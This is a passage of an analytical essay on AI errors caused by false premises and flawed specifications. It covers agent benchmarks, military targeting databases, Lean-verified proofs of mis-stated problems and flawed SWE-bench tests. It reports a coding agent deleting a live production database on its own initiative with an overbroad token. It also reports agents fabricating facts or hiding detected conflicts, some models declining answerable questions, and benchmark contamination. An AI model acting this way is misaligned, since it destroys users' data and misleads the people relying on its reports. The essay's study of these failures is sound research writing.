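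Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer does not fully explain the pattern.

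Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions inconsistency stayed the same or increased with size (this trend was noisy). The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

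Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is useful evidence against treating every capable system as a single-minded optimiser, but it bears less on flawed objectives than it may seem to.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model improves. If bias² falls from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 15, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. It also doesn't measure how much harm each error does, and a hundred garbled replies may matter less than one consistent mistake in the safety settings of a power grid.

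Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined right answers, and believed there was little misspecification in them. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. Greater capability may shrink the first gap, and the variance too, but it does not correct the objective. They worry that the second gap would come to dominate when the objective is poor. Gao and Pan deliberately built the second gap into their experiments, so their results do not conflict with those of Hägele and colleagues.

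Attempts to make AI more reliable may also leave errors that are mostly consistent. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. If the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 16, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 1 and the total error from 20 to 5. Bias then accounts for 80% of the error. NATO's reviewers in 1999 had the same problem with their shared database.

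### Searching for a flaw and inheriting one

The parked car and the bombed embassy both came from a system that carried out a bad specification well, but capability played a different role in each. The large network stopped the car because the flaw in the reward made stopping score higher than any other available action. The analyst's method put the embassy in the target folder without any search for the best-scoring option, and a better bomb would have hit the same building.

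A developer can limit over-optimisation by stopping early, for example by choosing from 147 answers instead of 60,000, but stopping early does not correct a false record. Dropping two bombs on the embassy instead of five would have done less damage, but they would still have missed the intended target, the procurement directorate.

The strike on the school in Minab resembles the embassy case, since planners acted faithfully on an outdated database entry. If software had moved the school up the target list because of something in that false entry, it would also be partly a case of search, but no public evidence suggests this. The 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders are also closer to the embassy case, though some of the locations recorded for the leaders were vague rather than false. Kunduz and Kabul fit neither pattern. At Kunduz, the records were correct but the crew fired on the wrong building.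 In the Kabul case, the analysts formed their false belief as they watched.

Lavender, as the Israeli officers describe it, most resembles the experiments with labels. The civil defence workers in its training data correspond to the wrongly labelled photographs. Affiliation with Hamas was a loose substitute for what the staff needed to know, as cost was for the health software.

Lavender is almost the reverse of best-of-n. In Gao's experiments, the errors were concentrated at the top of the ranking, so choosing more selectively eventually made the results worse. Lavender's results got worse with less selective choices, probably because its errors were more common further down. The pressure to optimise a bad measure came from superiors who demanded more targets each day, much as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory demanded more bottles.

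## Language models and agents given false or outdated premises

Wiener worried about machines that pursue the goal in their instructions instead of the one people want. A reasonable objection is that this worry is out of date, because modern language models usually work out what people mean. Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 forum post about OpenAI's GPT-4.

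Barnett was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had warned for years that a powerful AI might cause a disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagined a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out. Another, Nate Soares, described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and said in 2017 that this was fairly realistic for fiction about AI.

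Barnett distinguished specifying a goal that matches human judgement from getting an AI to pursue it. He argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that it generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked for. He concluded that specifying the goal was easier than MIRI had expected.

MIRI's researchers, in Barnett's summary, replied that they had doubted only whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. Soares wrote that most of the problem lay in directing a powerful system toward any goal at all. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was no evidence that an AI would care about human values, but he quoted papers and talks in which MIRI had described both understanding and caring as hard to achieve. Another MIRI researcher, Rob Bensinger, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected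 such good language ability so early. Barnett seems to be right about what MIRI had said earlier, though the experiments with flawed rewards show that developers can still train a system on a bad measure.

The exchange is about purposes and proxies, and a wrong fact is a different problem. A dog owner might ask an assistant how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram. If nobody has recorded the dog's weight, a sensible assistant asks for it. But if last year's file lists the weight as 10 kilograms and the dog now weighs 15, the assistant will recommend 50 milligrams instead of 75, even though it understood the owner and did the arithmetic correctly.

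Common sense can still help, because an assistant might notice the date on the file and, since puppies grow, ask whether the information is still current. How much this helps in practice depends on how often models do it.

### Unanswerable questions

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested 20 models on *abstention*, which means declining to answer definitively, or asking a question first, when the available information does not support a definite answer. They used 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had a false premise, lacked a necessary detail or were unclear. Others had no known answer, depended on opinion, or concerned events so recent that a model's knowledge might be out of date. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question from ordinary mathematics and science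 problems.

A small language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Larger models scored barely better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built on. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The researchers suspected that the reasoning models abstained less because their training rewarded only correct, definite answers, and never a response that the question had no answer.

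The judge's mistakes probably do not explain the drop. If the judge errs 12% of the time in each direction, true abstention rates of 60% and 40% would be measured as about 58% and 42%, so its errors would shrink the gap. A bigger limitation is that the 24% comes from only two models, both from early 2025.

Results for newer models are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object was missing from the picture, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Throughout the GPT-5.4 family, models abstained less often with more reasoning effort, which agrees with Meta's finding.

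Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found that newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. More capable models are therefore not consistently better or worse at abstaining, and the developer's training choices probably matter a good deal.

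Models may also detect more problems than they report. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not report it. This would help explain why Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often just by describing in the instructions when to abstain, with little increase in needless refusals.

### When agents could ask or look it up

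An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. It can ask questions and open files before it acts. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks to measure whether agents ask questions at the right moments. Each task had three to five gaps, which could be missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions, such as a query about schools in northern California that names southern ones. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about one of the gaps.

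Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they were given all the information, but between 5% and 39% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. The best result on the programming tasks was 9%.

These drops in success rate make the agents seem to ask less often than they did. Claude Opus 4.6, the best on database tasks, resolved 61% of the gaps. A task with four gaps needs all four answers, so at that rate a single attempt would succeed about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Trinh and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which raises the expected figure to about 36%, close to the 39% they measured. The two GPT models did worse because they asked about fewer than a quarter of the gaps and filled in the rest with assumptions.

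In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), asking the user questions improved agents' results on vague programming tasks by up to 74%, but the models had trouble telling vague tasks from clear ones.

Asking the user does not help if the user is also mistaken. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* with 64 tasks in which a simulated project owner had an incomplete or false understanding of the problem. In one task, checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs record that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice.

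Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when they received the full requirements. When they received only the owner's version of the requirements, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, even though they could have discovered every requirement from the project's code, records or test runs. Telling the models to treat the owner's request as evidence rather than a complete specification raised the share of individual requirements they met by 16 to 34 percentage points.

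The researchers examined 100 failures, including some by weaker models. In 10, the main fault was that the agent built what the owner believed was needed, although the records contradicted that belief. In 21, the agent's own test showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. The leading models also did better when breaking a requirement made a program misbehave than when they had to read about the requirement in the records. That is discouraging for target databases, because a ten-year-old entry does not make a program crash.

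### Old memories and false results

Many agents keep notes about earlier conversations, and these notes can become outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later information makes an earlier memory invalid, often without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work might later mention a broken leg. The best system answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it, as when a user with a broken leg asks for a new cycling route.

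An agent can also retrieve the right information and fail to act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the notes an agent retrieved included the correct, latest value in 55 of the hardest test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

The format of the answer can matter more than the model. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave models a memory that had kept an outdated number but lost the information needed to correct it. When the leading models could reply freely, they never gave the outdated number. When they had to fill in a form with a compulsory number field, they entered it between 72% and 100% of the time. With an empty memory and the same form, no model entered that number. The compulsory field left no room to express uncertainty, which was also true of the settings of the bombs aimed at Iraqi leaders.

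False information can also come from a tool in the middle of a task. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that 14 models received from web searches, other language models and a program that runs code. Some of the false search results were outdated, such as one that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor. Models repeated plausible false answers in 68% of searches, and in 56% of cases where they had answered the question correctly without searching. They repeated absurd answers, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, about 13% of the time. Plausible errors are therefore more dangerous, and outdated records are usually plausible because they were once true.

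Larger models were generally less likely to adopt false results, but in a smaller test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted about half of the plausible false search results. Two Qwen models noted a conflict in at least 88% of the calculations where they went on to report the wrong number. But across searches and calculations, only 4% of the final answers that adopted a false result warned the user.

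Yang and colleagues then tried three additional instructions on six of the models.

| Added instruction | Correct answers when search results are true | False search results adopted | False calculations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
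| Report any conflict to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare prevents the most errors in searches, lowering adoption of false results by 7.8 points. But it also makes models less likely to accept true results, which lowers accuracy by 3.3 points when the results are true. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction is worthwhile only when about 30% or more of the results are false. The instruction to verify does not measurably lower accuracy, so it is the better choice for a search engine that is usually right.

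Verification helped only a little with searches, perhaps partly because of the test's design. The researchers had assigned one false answer to each question, so a second search would tend to repeat it, which is another case of circular validation.

Other experiments find that agents cope better when a tool reports an error than when it returns wrong data. In *RITE* (2026), which used online shopping tasks, plausible but wrong tool results cut success to about half and did more damage than error messages in the same places. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently presenting made-up information, usually because it had accepted bad data as soon as it arrived.

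To avoid most wrong answers, agents in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) needed both a reason to doubt a result and permission not to answer. Agents that were only warned about a suspicious result became less confident but kept supplying a number, and they gave a wrong answer about 70% of the time. Adding a short instruction that allowed them to reply "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18%. The same instruction had no effect without evidence that something was wrong.

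### Two deleted databases

Similar mistakes have destroyed real data. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into an obstacle, it decided "entirely on its own initiative", as PocketOS's founder Jer Crane put it, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's real data.

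When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This fits the events but is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of its own log whether or not the explanation is true.

The hosting company, Railway, published its version of events in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. When the agent sent a valid request to delete a volume, Railway's interface deleted the volume immediately. A customer who deleted it through the website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

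Abdelwahab blamed the agent's poor ability to distinguish live systems from test systems, but admitted that Railway had made the most powerful kind of token the easiest one to create. Railway had an interest in sharing the blame, but the admission makes the account more credible. Railway's interface precisely executed the agent's mistaken request. The agent's own error was less like the one at Minab, because nobody had given it a false record or asked it to delete anything. It made up a fact it needed, as the models did with the unanswerable mathematics problems.

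In another case, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a second website. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised keeping the two sites apart, but Grigorev thought this wasn't worth the trouble and expense. The agent had a record to follow because Grigorev managed the servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes them according to a "state file" that lists what exists.

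Grigorev was working on a new laptop and had forgotten to copy the state file to it. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing site as if it were not there and began to create duplicates. During the clean-up, Claude Code loaded the old state file, which listed the real site, and instructed Terraform to destroy what was listed. This erased the live system, including a database with years of course records. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake, which left the software unable to distinguish what was real and what was safe to delete.

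The state file correctly described the real site, but the agent used it as a list of duplicates. Lewis and Ilachinski would call this a misassociation. Grigorev puts much of the blame on himself. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that his first mistake was sharing infrastructure between the sites, and that he knew the project so well that changing it felt natural.

These accidents still happen with newer models. In July 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. News stories cannot show how common such accidents are.

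Controlled tests suggest that these failures are not rare. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed. The models did worst when two sources contradicted each other, handling both tasks correctly in only 28% of those pairs. In tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had shown it to the agent. The models did not abstain more reliably when the task would change something, such as cancelling a flight, than when it only required a report.

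### What caution costs

An agent that asks about everything is hardly worth having. Trinh and colleagues therefore scored their agents on both precision *P*, the share of questions that were useful, and recall *R*, the share of gaps resolved, with the formula

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives it an F1 score of 14.5%.

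The paired tasks show the same trade-off. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the sound tasks and correctly abstained on 65.4% of the unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and abstained on 79.0%. They tied for first place, each handling both tasks correctly in just under 60% of pairs. Which is preferable depends on whether a needless refusal or a wrong action does more harm. The trade-off is fairly loose, since the correlation between the two abilities across models and types of task was only −0.25.

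More recent models can be very cautious. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about how land had changed over four decades of satellite images, and always allowed them to answer that the evidence was insufficient. When it was insufficient, ten models said so in at least 30 of 36 runs. But some also declined questions they could have answered. The figures below are calculated from the published rates for 41 questions that required a map.

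| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 40.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 28.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 49.6% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 71.6% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 69.1% | 22.0% |

GPT-6 Sol gives about 31 more right answers and 19.5 more wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-6 Astra. Sol is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Astra seems better for checking a target list, since an analyst can examine whatever it declines. But Astra often declined without careful study, usually after two or three tool calls and without opening an image. Of the 25 image-recognition questions that Astra declined every time, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 correctly every time.

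These results give some support to Albergotti's sources, who thought software could have spotted the school in Minab. A capable agent can look through more images and records than an analyst has time for and compare ones that nobody had thought to connect, but it can find an error this way only if it opens them.

Cross-checks can also prevent many wrong answers while losing fewer right ones. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, a program that checks whether tool results are arithmetically consistent. For example, a shop's orders with a discount and its orders without one must add up to all its orders. With faults in a quarter of the tool results, agents using SilentGuard answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of their answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without it. If the unprotected agent answers everything, SilentGuard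 removes about 22 wrong answers per hundred tasks and loses about 11 right ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good.

Training may help further. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking useful questions and resolving more of the gaps. The model improved at both and completed more tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

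## Correct proofs of the wrong statement and tests that reject right answers

When an agent gives a wrong answer, it may have been given a false premise or reasoned badly, and finding out which often takes some work. In formal mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof, which almost rules out bad reasoning, so any remaining error is probably in the statement being proved. Programming benchmarks are similar because a computer runs the tests and reports exactly which ones a program passed, so the main doubt is whether the tests check for the right behavior.

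### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, describes Lean's design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. Whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof, the kernel rejects it if a step does not follow from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results.

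The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out several levels of checking. For everyday work, two blue ticks beside a theorem are enough, though they appear even when the theorem relies on an earlier result whose proof is unfinished and filled in with the placeholder "sorry". A second check exposes these gaps by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. A third runs the stored proofs through Lean's kernel again. At the strictest level, a trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The manual groups unreviewed AI proofs with malicious ones because either might exploit a weakness in the system.

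After all this, the manual still lists a few things that could be wrong. One is a bug in the kernel, and Lean has had at least one that could have let a false proof through. Running several independently written kernels would guard against that. Another is human error in the trusted statement, which extra kernels would not catch because each would check the proof against the same mistaken statement.

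The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", since Lean attaches no meaning to the name. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The code lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

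Lean compiles that statement, but nobody can prove it, because forgetting to exclude 0 made the claim too strong. People find such mistakes when their proofs fail. A mistake that makes a claim too weak is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds.

### The problem Erdős wrote down in 1997

On 30 November 2025, Lean users learned that Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, had solved problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Aristotle had found a proof and written it in Lean by itself.

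The problem starts with a few whole numbers, the bases, each at least 3. Take 3, 4 and 7, and list their powers:

1, 3, 9, 27, …

1, 4, 16, 64, …

1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. Erdős assumed that the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. Here the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and their sum is exactly 1.

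The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Go through the entries in order of size, and let *x* be the next one. If *dᵐ* is the first power of *d* that is not below *x*, the smaller powers of *d* add up to

1 + *d* + … + *dᵐ*⁻¹ = (*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1) ≥ (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).

Summed over all the bases, this is at least *x* − 1. So if the earlier entries make every number up to their total, they reach at least *x* − 1, and adding *x* extends the run without a gap. The run starts at 1, so it covers every whole number.

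The short proof depends on the 1 at the start of each list. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder question, in which the sums may use only *dᵏ* and higher powers, for any chosen *k* of 1 or more. They also required the bases to have no common factor, because if every base were a multiple of 3, every sum would be too. With *k* = 1, the smallest entries for the bases 3, 4 and 7 are 3, 4, 7 and 9, and no sum of them equals 5, 6 or 8. The short proof doesn't work here, and showing that such gaps eventually stop requires a different argument.

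In 1997, Erdős restated the problem in two collections without the restriction on small powers. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis" and so turned the problem into a consequence of a known result. Nobody noticed until Aristotle solved the weaker version in a matter of hours.

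In a discussion among Lean users, Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in print. But he said that the question was about as hard as a competition problem and that the solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question. He was puzzled that the 1996 paper never mentioned the easy solution, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it.

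So Aristotle's proof and Lean's check were both correct, and any mistake was Erdős's. A mathematician who found a half-page solution to a problem that had been open for almost thirty years would probably have suspected the wording, but a program that searches for any valid proof does not favor the difficult reading.

The same thing happened with problem 728, which asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Both *a* and *b* must be larger than some small fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* must exceed *n* + *C* log *n* for a given number *C*. Setting *a* = *b* = *n* satisfies the problem as written for any large *n*, because both products are then *n*!*n*! and *a* + *b* is 2*n*. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, records the missing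 condition that *a* + *b* must also stay below *n* + *C*′ log *n* for a slightly larger number *C*′. This rules out *a* = *b* = *n* for large *n*, because 2*n* is far above that limit.

According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a first AI proof settled one reading of the website's vague problem statement, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that reading. The website's users then worked out which version was the real problem. On 5 January 2026, the person who had obtained the first proof asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, which it did.

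When the Aristotle news broke, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, wanted someone to confirm that the formal statement was right and that nobody had already solved the problem before people got excited. The second check matters too. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that an AI search through 700 Erdős problems labelled "open" addressed 13, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. Those eight labels were wrong, like the old address of the Chinese embassy, but the errors only wasted some effort.

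### What mathematicians now have to read

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who hears that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" will assume that Lean has checked the conjecture.

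A release from December has a smaller gap of this kind. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted OpenAI's proof that there is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The accompanying papers make the stronger claim that there are infinitely many.

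An expert can usually compare a formal statement with the informal one easily if the formal statement is only a few lines long. But Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked, does not yet define many of the objects used in modern research. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code, not counting any proof.

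The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. People need to check only the 5,600 or so lines of definitions that give the statement its meaning, because Lean's kernel can check the rest. If an expert could check 40 lines an hour, the definitions would take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, while reading everything would take about three years. In November, Lean users had apparently still not checked all the definitions, since Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, had not heard of anyone who claimed to have checked those of the exceptional groups on the list.

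Xena argues that the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If someone had defined the largest exceptional group, the Monster, incorrectly, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a faulty definition let in groups that do not belong on the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, as problem 124 was with the 1s included, and a successful proof would not reveal the fault.

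Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but that people still need to verify the statements. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but fear that doing it badly, as fast as possible, would probably cause lasting damage. One reason for concern is that a bad definition in a shared library would affect every statement that used it, much as an error in a target database carries over into each folder.

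### The review of the Yang–Mills proof

For some results, the statement is so difficult that experts need weeks to judge it. Yang–Mills theories are the mathematical basis of the modern physics of nuclear forces. Yang and Mills wrote down the first in 1954, according to *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons by a physicist. Physicists have used these theories successfully for decades without a proof that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced such a proof, with a Lean version, and asked a group of physicists to examine it. David Gross chairs the group, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

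The committee left checking the steps of the proof to the computer. In early November, the committee was comparing the definitions and the problem statement in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It had finished by 25 November, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

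OpenAI supplied a formal statement as the test of its claim, but the committee found the statement "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee members then wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

Physicists have lists of axioms that any quantum field theory should satisfy. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, proved in Lean that the free field, a theory whose particles never interact, satisfies one such list in four dimensions. A theorem stating only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms would therefore be correct, but it would not involve Yang–Mills theory. To exclude the free field, the statement has to describe the forces as well. The weakness in OpenAI's test was evidently much smaller, but it took people who knew the theory well to find it.

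The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on, which no proof checker tests for. The committee's decision to withhold the material during the review was controversial. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but not that a group should set that policy for itself. It therefore released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, with a list of the known problems.

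### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark is a set of test items for comparing AI systems, and the label errors in image collections show that its answer key can be wrong. Programming benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fault was fixed. The AI changes the code, and hidden tests, mostly written for the original human fix, determine whether it has succeeded.

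OpenAI knew from the start that such tests could be unfair, so it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound. The best models' scores later improved more slowly, rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were limiting further gains and reported the result in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

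At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. For example, the tests for one problem, from a tool called pylint, import a function named "get_annotation" that the problem description does not mention. A programmer who fixes the fault but gives the function another name fails immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description mentions only a single missing answer from a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three faults together and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

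The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult, not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed, even though each was reviewed three times. OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tests, since that excuses its own models' failures, but the benchmark is public and anyone can see the mismatch in the examples.

### How flawed items come to dominate the failures

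Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong for 50 of them (5%), and no model ever gives the key's wrong answers. Each model is then marked wrong on all 50.

| Score | Failures | Failures due to the answer key | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 95% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

If a share *m* of the items is flawed and a model scores *s*, flawed items make up *m*/(1 − *s*) of its failures. When *m* is 5%, a model that scores 50% makes nine real mistakes for every failure caused by a flawed item. A model that scores 95% has made no real mistakes, so a developer who tries to fix its remaining failures will be training it to give wrong answers. The answer key is equally flawed in both cases. Similarly, false target records come to account for most of a bombing campaign's failures as its other errors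 become rarer.

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that scores above 95% can be worse than one that scores lower. A model that answers every question correctly scores 950. Another model that has seen the answer key might get ten of the sound questions wrong but repeat 20 of the key's errors. It would score 940 + 20 = 960 and rank higher.

OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter around that version. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so those problems had been in their training data.

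The flawed problems probably made up a large share of the remaining failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 of the 500 problems. If it failed all 82 flawed ones, they would account for 86% of its failures. If it passed 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 may have done, the other 51 would still account for more than half.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

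If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, but a score of 80.3% means 587 passes. At least 75 of those passes must have come from broken tasks. Some may be lucky guesses about what the hidden tests required. Others may be wrong solutions that the tests failed to catch. The engineers thought 9.4% of all the tasks had tests that missed part of the requested feature. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find such cases because it covered only problems that a model had often failed.

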